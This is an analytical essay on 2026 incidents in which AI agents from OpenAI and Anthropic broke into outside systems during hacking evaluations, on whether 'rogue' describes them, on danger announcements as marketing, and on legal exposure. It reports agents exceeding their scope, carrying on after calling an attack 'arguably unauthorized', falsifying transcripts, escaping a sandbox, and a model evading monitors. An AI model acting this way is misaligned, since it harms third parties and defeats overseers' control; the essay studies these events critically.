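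The objection about blame is more persuasive. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warned two months before the intrusion that describing AI in human terms in policy can shift perceived agency away from developers. Cools made the same point about OpenAI, adding that "a human decision" had switched off the safeguards.

Calling a model "rogue" shifts blame away from the company by giving the story a single culprit, whether or not the phrase attributes a mind to the machine. Newspapers called Nick Leeson a "rogue trader" after his unauthorised deals brought down Barings, a British bank, in 1995. Leeson had a will, but the phrase could still draw attention away from the bank, which had let him both make the trades and oversee the office that settled them. Blaming "a software fault" would benefit a company nearly as much as blaming "a rogue AI".

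Describing models as pursuing goals can also support criticism of companies. NYU's *What Went Wrong* has "Went Rogue" in its title, but in it the computer scientist Justin Cappos explains that models pursue an assigned goal by any means available unless somebody trains them not to. He adds that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally. "By any means" is too strong, since a few agents held back, but his explanation clearly does not excuse OpenAI.

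Bender and Inie advise assigning agency to people, which works well for most sentences about AI. Following that advice strictly here would produce sentences like "OpenAI used its models to hack Hugging Face", which is false because nobody at OpenAI chose that target. An accurate account needs the people as the subject of some sentences and the agents as the subject of others.

### Five claims in one word

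"Rogue" combines at least five claims, and the evidence for them varies a great deal:

- **Unintended:** the people running the system did not want the action.
- **Goal-directed:** the system adjusted its steps to reach some result.
- **Limit recognised:** the system registered that the action was out of bounds.
- **Concealed:** the system hid what it did.
- **Hostile:** the system aimed to hurt people or defeat their control for its own sake.

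| Case | Unintended | Goal-directed | Limit recognised | Concealed | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Yes | Yes | Yes, by some agents | Partly, mostly from a scoring program | No evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Knew the target was real, assumed it was allowed | None found | No evidence |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | Raised, then explained away | None found | No evidence |
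| Anthropic's research model | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it stopped | None found | No evidence |
| AISI's live-internet test | Yes | Yes | Mixed evidence | Yes | No evidence |
| Mythos Preview's sandbox test | Only the public posts | Yes, for the escape | Unclear | No | No evidence |
| Philadelphia murder tip | Yes | Yes, in a small way | No sign of it | Wrote as an eyewitness, motive unclear | No evidence |

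The Meta and Google cases are missing because too little is public about what those models wrote.

OpenAI conceded the first claim in August, when it wrote that its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Goal-directed behaviour is also easy to show, and it distinguishes these incidents from an ordinary software crash. Whether a model recognised limits or hid its actions varies by case and even by individual agent, so no single word can cover them all.

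No case supports the claim of hostility, which is probably what many readers first associate with "rogue AI". The evidence has gaps, since METR worried that its AI assistants had described the agents' reasoning too charitably, but the known harm is easier to explain as a means of finishing a task than as hostility. A system that will damage a stranger's computers to pass a test is still dangerous, even if it isn't hostile.

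If "went rogue" means only that a system knowingly went beyond its task, the phrase is true of some of OpenAI's agents. It fits most of the other cases poorly. Even in headlines about OpenAI, it is a poor choice because readers cannot tell which of the five claims the writer is making.

### "Just a misconfiguration"

The opposite frame also has problems. *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by Chris O'Brien (2026), appeared under the line "Recent AI breakouts reveal evaluation flaws, not rogue models". Newport similarly concluded that nothing "fundamentally surprising or scary" had happened.

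Newport wrote this on 27 July, a month before the public learned that hundreds of agents had coordinated the attack and that some had written that the attack was out of bounds. Flaws in the evaluation explain how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why some stopped and most did not. Anthropic made the same mistake about its own models in July and corrected it in September.

The framing affects what people try to fix. Closing the connection is enough if the problem is only a misconfiguration. But if the model also tends to ignore limits when a task is hard, the company has to change how it trains and monitors the model, since the next user may give it internet access on purpose. The term "misconfiguration" can even obscure who was responsible, because it leaves out who set up the system.

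Blaming the company also depends on what the model tends to do, because weak containment is careless mainly when the model is likely to escape. Newport cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that the intrusion left staff "unsurprised". This is some of the most damaging evidence against OpenAI, but only because the models were likely to behave this way.

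### Rewriting a headline

On 22 July, The Irish Times ran a New York Times story as *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026). The full headline continued "and hacked another tech company". *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) used "claims" instead of "says", which invites doubt about a claim OpenAI had not made in those words.

"Hacked another tech company" is accurate and should stay in some form. "Went rogue" should go, because on that day nobody outside OpenAI could know whether the models had recognised a limit. The headline also needs the company's main choice, which OpenAI had disclosed the day before. A better version would be:

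**OpenAI says it cut safeguards for a hacking test and its models broke into Hugging Face**

This is three words longer than the original. OpenAI is the subject of the decision and the models are the subject of the break-in. "OpenAI says" now introduces only things that OpenAI had said. By the end of August, when the missed warnings and some of the agents' reasoning were public, an editor could have been harder on both:

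**OpenAI missed warnings before its AI agents, some noting it was off limits, hacked Hugging Face**

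## Announcements that a model is dangerous, and whether they are marketing

### GPT-2 in 2019

Critics suspected OpenAI of profiting from fear long before its models broke into another company. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications". The company published a much smaller model as an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

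On the day GPT-2 was announced, a Guardian headline suggested that the model might be too dangerous to release and attributed this view to its creators, but OpenAI had not written that. The phrase stayed in use. AbuAssar's *OpenAI's GPT-2* puts "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks as OpenAI's own judgement, next to a genuine quotation that mentions only concerns. In 2026, the word "rogue" was similarly attributed to the company with "OpenAI says", though it was not OpenAI's word.

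In May 2019 OpenAI began to call its approach to GPT-2 a "staged release", MIT Technology Review reported. The version released in February was 8 percent of the full size, the next was about a quarter, and a larger one followed in August. Meanwhile, research partners studied the full model. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the partners found that the model's output could be as credible as New York Times articles, but that OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had released. Five other groups had already replicated the full model. OpenAI released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

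The lack of misuse does little to show that the warning was a false alarm, because OpenAI was holding back the strongest version for most of the time it spent looking for misuse. The five replications count more against OpenAI's decision, because they suggest that withholding the model delayed similar models by a few months at best. The delay also cost OpenAI little revenue, since it was not yet selling access to its language models. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision anyway, arguing that AI research cannot progress sustainably unless researchers consider how people might misuse what they release.

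### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The company claimed in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread to careless or hostile users.

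The announcement combined a claim about the model's capability, a forecast of harm and a judgement that restricting access was the right response. The evidence published with it was mostly about capability. Anthropic described three flaws that software maintainers had since fixed. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

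For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from a document describing the flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April.

Few people could test the model. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. AISI also tested it.

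Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model, promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits probably cost Anthropic much less than their face value, because it set the model's price. The credits also introduced large companies to a product they could later buy for $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In October Anthropic moved the project's members into a permanent three-tier access programme, open to qualified security professionals.

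### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. This is the top tier of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous abilities. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

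- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did well on these too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a protected operating system.

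Outsiders could check only part of this. OpenAI was still reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, so it could not publish them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, the contractor involved in several of the year's containment incidents, did this work with OpenAI.

Anthropic had kept its model off general sale, but OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating and 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI initially limited the model's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. According to the blogger Goryachev (2026), the model was off by default for enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it.

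OpenAI did accept some disruption. It paused certain training for two weeks, held back some larger training runs until 28 August, and warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. However, the training pause was a response to the Hugging Face intrusion, so not all of the disruption should be attributed to the rating. OpenAI also benefited, because it could launch what it called its most capable widely available model as one whose power it had taken seriously.

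### The two explanations

One explanation for these announcements is that calling a model dangerous advertises how capable it is. A company that wants to find flaws in its software will want the model that finds the most, and investors may take "dangerous" to mean "valuable". Fear can also lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

People who hold this view stress different parts of it. The computer scientist John Thickstun made the point about investors in the AP's story on the Hugging Face intrusion. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, argued in 2023 that large companies were exaggerating AI's risks to prompt regulation that would hurt their competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators.

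The other explanation is that companies disclose these abilities because they are real and staying silent would be worse. Software flaws exist whether or not anyone announces them, and defenders need time to fix them before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic and OpenAI both explain their announcements this way. Willison, the independent programmer who keeps the list of incidents, thought the restriction on Mythos sounded necessary.

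Rivals caught up quickly, which supports this second view. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations, soon after Mythos Preview became the first. A warning delayed until the danger was certain might have come too late to be useful.

### Costly and cheap statements

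A company can call its model dangerous whether or not it is, so the statement alone is weak evidence. Suppose a reader initially thinks a new model is as likely to be dangerous as not. If a company with a dangerous model would make a certain announcement with probability *a*, and a company without one would make it with probability *b*, then the probability that the model is dangerous, given the announcement, is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

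If the publicity is worth having either way, *a* might be 90 percent and *b* 80 percent, and the probability rises only from 50 to 53 percent. If the announcement involves a sacrifice that deters most bluffers, *a* might be 60 percent and *b* 10 percent, and the probability rises from 50 to 86 percent.

An action supports a company's claim that its model is dangerous only if it would hurt the company more if the claim were false. Donating $4 million costs the same whether or not the claim is true. Letting a government laboratory test the model and publish the results would do little harm to an honest company but could humiliate one that is bluffing, so outside testing is better evidence of danger than a large donation.

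The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | If the aim is to promote | If the aim is to warn |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Close to a product launch | As soon as the company knows, even at a bad moment |
| Detail | Impressive results that are hard to check | Methods, limits and unflattering findings |
| Costs accepted | Small, or recovered through later sales | Lost sales, delays, stopped work |
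| Outside access | Customers and friendly testers | Testers who are free to publish bad results |
| Later confirmation | Smaller abilities than claimed, unless the advertising was honest | Abilities hold up |

### Timing and detail

OpenAI published its first warning about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion. It had admitted less than three weeks earlier that its models broke into Hugging Face, so this was an awkward time to announce a model that was even better at hacking. The confirmed rating looks more like part of a launch campaign, but OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards before release, so a company that only wanted to warn people might well have published it at the same time.

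Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it. The delay is consistent with normal practice among security researchers, who tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell everyone else. It also let Anthropic launch with some of the world's largest companies as partners.

Both companies published details that an advertiser would probably have left out. Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos had posted its sandbox exploit online without being asked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model. Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought, and it sometimes succeeded when researchers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

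But four of the overview's seven points were claims that Astra was safer or better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, found the comparison unintentionally comic, as if Astra were the guest you could trust at a formal dinner, and noted that Astra had exceeded its permitted scope in independent tests. These claims of good behaviour probably deserve more suspicion than the claims of danger, because the commercial motive for them is more direct.

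Anthropic gave up more sales than OpenAI did, which is stronger evidence that its warning was not marketing. But Mythos Preview's high price suggests that it may have been expensive to run, in which case a general release would have been less profitable than it looks. Danger claims also create legal risk for both companies, because plaintiffs now quote them in lawsuits.

### What outsiders found about Mythos

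The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first results soon after Anthropic's announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take people an estimated 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

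This confirmed a real advance, but the target was easy because the simulated company had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The model also failed a simulation of an industrial control system, although a newer version later solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder reported.

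The most useful test of the accusation of hype is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch separated finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The uncertainty was wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even three months is a noticeable jump.

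Epoch was less sure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The increase could reflect a better model, or simply Anthropic's $100 million in credits and other new spending on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch concluded that Mythos was not just hype, and that wide access would force organisations to fix flaws much faster.

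### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found and that it has reported, or plans to report, to software maintainers. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck compared the ledger with Anthropic's claims. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives these figures:

| Status | Findings | Share of all findings |
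|---|---|---|
| Claimed by Anthropic | 26,153 | 100% |
| Listed in the ledger | 2,736 | 10.5% |
| Reported, not confirmed as fixed | 2,096 | 8% |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 0.9% |
| Fixed | 202 | 0.8% |

By November, VulnCheck counted 217 fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The flaws could be real even though few have been fixed, because people have to check each finding, report it and write a repair. Anthropic acknowledges that human review is the slowest step. According to a later version of Anthropic's own dashboard, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94 percent of them. Garrity doubts an earlier confirmation rate because the ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. But maintainers may well reject a bad report sooner than they repair a real flaw, so that comparison could make the findings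 look worse than they are.

The severity ratings are a bigger problem for Anthropic. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. If the maintainers' rate held for all the flaws that outside firms confirmed, about 3,100 would still be high or critical. The April claim of "thousands" could therefore be true, but it relied on Claude's ratings, which were more severe than those of the people who had to fix the software.

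Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports of supposed flaws from Mythos. Only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. He saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so the result is weaker evidence about neglected software.

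VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has its own interest in the subject, but it showed its figures, and Garrity still called AI tools incredibly valuable. The count casts more doubt on Anthropic's claim to have helped defenders than on its claim about the model's skill. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is repaired, and 18 of the flaws Anthropic found had been patched before it reported them.

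### AISI's December test of the Astra models

On 1 December the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results from Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Earlier AISI networks contained a weak route that the designers had left for models to find. Zero Energy had no such route and had stronger security controls, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

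| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated defences, but no security team watching and responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. This was roughly the access an attacker would have after gaining a foothold, but the models had no login details.

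AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The results fit the condition of carrying out a new attack from start to finish, since nobody had planted a route and the models built their own tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that the network was not trivially easy to attack, though AISI noted that more time or different prompts might have helped that model. But the Astra models started with a foothold inside the network, so "from start to finish" slightly overstates what they did. The test also did not examine whether they can find unknown flaws across many real-world systems.

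AISI's test results are much better evidence than OpenAI's own announcement, because AISI doesn't sell Astra and OpenAI risked embarrassment by letting AISI test it without safeguards. The results cannot show whether OpenAI was right to release the model, because that depends on how well the safeguards work.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, uses the time of the single fastest run, about a third of the median. The article reports the median and that the safeguards were off. The headline's strongest wording, "blew through", came from a public official, AISI chief executive Henry de Zoete, and not from OpenAI.

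### Why a true claim can still be promotional

A company's warning about its model's hacking ability may be true and still work as marketing, and independent tests that confirm the danger make the marketing more effective. Security teams want a model that can break into software so that they can fix weak points before attackers find them, so evidence of the danger is also evidence that the product works. AISI's December results are both a serious public warning and a strong endorsement for OpenAI.

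Confirmation of a company's warning therefore rules out a bluff but is weak evidence of its motive. OpenAI's employees may have been worried about Astra while its sales staff were pleased with the rating. A company can also promote itself by choosing which true facts to state, as OpenAI did in its July statement on the Hugging Face intrusion.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* used the Hugging Face intrusion to argue that the whole industry needs stronger security standards. OpenAI wants governments to place security requirements on developers, services that run models, and the businesses and people who use them. Such rules could burden small firms that host open-weight models, which compete with OpenAI's. They would also bind OpenAI, whose own controls had just failed, and they might be good rules even if OpenAI gained from them.

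## Legal and reputational consequences of what companies say

A company's statement that its own model is dangerous may later come up in a lawsuit, a regulator's demand for documents or a shareholder complaint. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the 2026 incidents by early December, so most of these actions are possible but untested.

| Route | What it depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|
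| Nonprofits' suit in San Francisco | Whether frontier development is unlawful, with executives' warnings as evidence | **Alleged**, November 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Whether companies misled or unfairly harmed consumers | **Pending**; no public accusation |
| California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act | Duties to report incidents, keep safety promises and not mislead | **In force**; reach over the incidents unsettled |
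| Anthropic's share offering | Whether investors learned enough | **Filed**, October 2026 |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Whether a person intended the access | **In force**; unsettled for agents that nobody directed |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Whether a company answers for its chatbot | **Decided**, February 2024 |

### A warning quoted back as evidence

On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a California judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the plaintiffs rely partly on the companies' own acknowledgments that AI could someday destroy humanity. As examples of such remarks, it cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes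 "really, really badly" at one in four, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who spoke of "civilization destruction".

Courts normally restrict hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that its content is true. They make an exception when a party's opponent uses the party's own words against it. Plaintiffs can therefore quote a company's chief executive to show that the company knew of a risk.

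Knowledge matters most in negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for it in 1947: a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Suppose closing a test's route to the internet costs $1 million and a break-in would do $50 million of damage. If the chance of a break-in is 1 percent, the expected harm is $0.5 million and the precaution looks optional. At 5 percent, the expected harm is $2.5 million and leaving the route open looks careless. A company's earlier statements can help prove the higher probability.

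Amodei's one-in-four estimate would contribute little to that calculation, because it covers every developer and the whole future of AI. OpenAI's admissions about the warnings it missed are much more useful to a plaintiff. In its technical report, however, OpenAI qualified them with the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The phrase helps OpenAI, because courts judge care by what people knew or should have known at the time. A plaintiff would do better to quote OpenAI's blog post, which says "should have".

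The nonprofits are making a harder claim than negligence over one incident. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop a business practice that breaks another law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they name five practices as unlawful, including developing artificial general intelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. Swenson reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computers, which resembles California's definition of a nuisance. Executives' warnings alone can't prove this claim, because a person may sincerely believe that a technology is dangerous and still break no law by building it.

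The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats. This argument has precedent, because California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna. Persuading a judge to freeze the main work of five leading AI companies will probably be much harder.

The full title of the plaintiffs' press release, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), describes systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". The incidents of 2026 support the claim about cyberattacks, but the claim about bioweapons is an allegation about what the models could help people do.

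Staying silent might not protect a company from such suits. Plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents once a case reaches discovery. If those documents showed that staff had discussed a danger privately, the company would have to explain the danger and why it had not disclosed it.

### A claim tested as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive or harm anyone.

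The FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, as Curi first reported for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). A person familiar with the inquiry told Axios that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long. According to that account, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), officials wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

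On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its share-offering documents, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Subpoenas and demands for testimony are ways of gathering evidence and do not mean that the agency has found or alleged a violation.

The request for marketing materials bears most directly on what companies say, because officials can compare those materials with the incident records. Safety claims are the most open to challenge. If a company told customers that it kept its tests isolated while its staff knew otherwise, the FTC would have a fairly conventional case. OpenAI's phrase "highly isolated environment" would be harder to challenge, because it appeared in an account of a failure and probably didn't influence any purchases.

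Exaggerated claims of danger could also be deceptive if they made a product look more capable than it was. The FTC has already pursued such claims about AI. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without ever testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000. An official could similarly ask what evidence Anthropic had in April for its claim of "thousands" of high-severity flaws, given that the severity ratings came from Claude. The UK AI Security Institute's tests would help Anthropic and OpenAI because they independently confirmed impressive hacking abilities.

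The nonprofits' case is stronger if the executives meant their warnings and had good grounds for them, whereas a case about hype would require the warnings to be unsupported. A company would find it hard to dismiss its warnings as careless remarks in San Francisco while defending them as careful science in Washington.

### Ratings that trigger duties

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, makes some safety promises enforceable. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

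Under SB 53, a danger rating can have legal effects. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, its framework called for stronger safeguards, and the law let the attorney general enforce that commitment. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had already alleged in February that OpenAI released a coding model with a high cyber rating without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI disputed the allegation. Companies may respond to this legal exposure by choosing lower ratings or writing vaguer frameworks.

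SB 53 also prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. On its face, the ban covers statements that exaggerate the risk as well as those that understate it, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's July explanation of its incidents, which it withdrew in September, probably did not violate the law, because the damage was far below those thresholds and the company's public correction is some evidence of good faith.

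California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident qualify only if injury, death or catastrophic harm actually occurs. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case might qualify, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Anthropic found no concealment in its hacking incidents, so those probably fall outside the duty to report. The law may therefore not have required developers to report most of the year's containment incidents.

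The EU's AI Act imposes a wider duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed allows five days for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and Constantin points out that it may not apply to the model that did most of the work at Hugging Face.

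That model was OpenAI's internal prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale but ran few of the attacking agents, so the duty may depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller role. In July, OpenAI corrected its account to say that it had never planned to release the prototype. A model on its way to market would be harder to exclude from the rules, but nothing suggests that OpenAI made the correction for legal reasons. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, after the intrusion.

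### What Anthropic told investors

American companies must describe their main risks before they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and conceded that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

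Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber evaluations. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. The company added that it had no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight. An investor who read only that sentence would not learn that Anthropic had identified recklessness in its models in September.

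Securities law gives companies a reason to make this kind of disclosure. Once the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) declares a registration statement effective, people who buy the shares can sue the company over an important false statement or omission in it, usually without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. A company can also be sued for describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue such a claim against Facebook, which had warned that outsiders might misuse people's data when a political consultancy had already done so. Anthropic protects itself against the same complaint by listing its incidents.

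Companies face far more legal liability for leaving risks out of a prospectus than for including too many, so a cautious lawyer would list many dangers whether or not the company took them seriously. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The State of AI, a website about the industry, is therefore only half right when it argues that Anthropic had little to lose by discussing existential risk, which even helped its brand, but that a prospectus is different because it carries legal liability. Anthropic's specific admissions are better evidence of candour than the length of its list. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques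 and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

Some readers thought Anthropic had said too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to look like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that it had said little about risks to people other than investors. A prospectus is written for people buying shares, so harm to outsiders appears in it mostly as a cost to the company. For example, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which would mean uninsured losses for the company and could also mean that nobody is able to pay the victims.

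Nolan's article also uses the word "rogue", which does not appear in the passages it quotes from the filing. Its first heading is about Anthropic's "own models going rogue", while the company wrote of models "operating outside of our intended controls".

Telling officials that a model is dangerous also gives them a reason to restrict it. Anthropic warned that its public positions on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", in a passage quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It listed the FTC inquiry and the possible return of export controls among its disputes with Washington. In June, Roytburg (2026) had already described the government's power to shut the company down as a problem for investors, in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*.

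Government retaliation is a separate problem that courts have begun to rule on. In August, a federal district court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech after a dispute over military uses of Claude. But in September, a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

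### Unauthorised access when nobody gave the order

Unlike the laws above, which cover companies' statements, laws against hacking cover conduct, and a company's description of the event matters mainly as evidence. The principal American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its main unauthorised-access offences apply only if a person "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. Some of them cover reckless or even accidental damage, but the access itself must be intentional. Congress chose the word "intentionally" to avoid punishing people who had opened someone else's files by mistake.

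A company can be guilty through the acts and knowledge of its employees, but a model is not an employee, so a prosecutor would have to find a person with the necessary intention. The OpenAI agent called its attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. That note would be close to a confession if a human hacker had written it, but it is very weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff intended.

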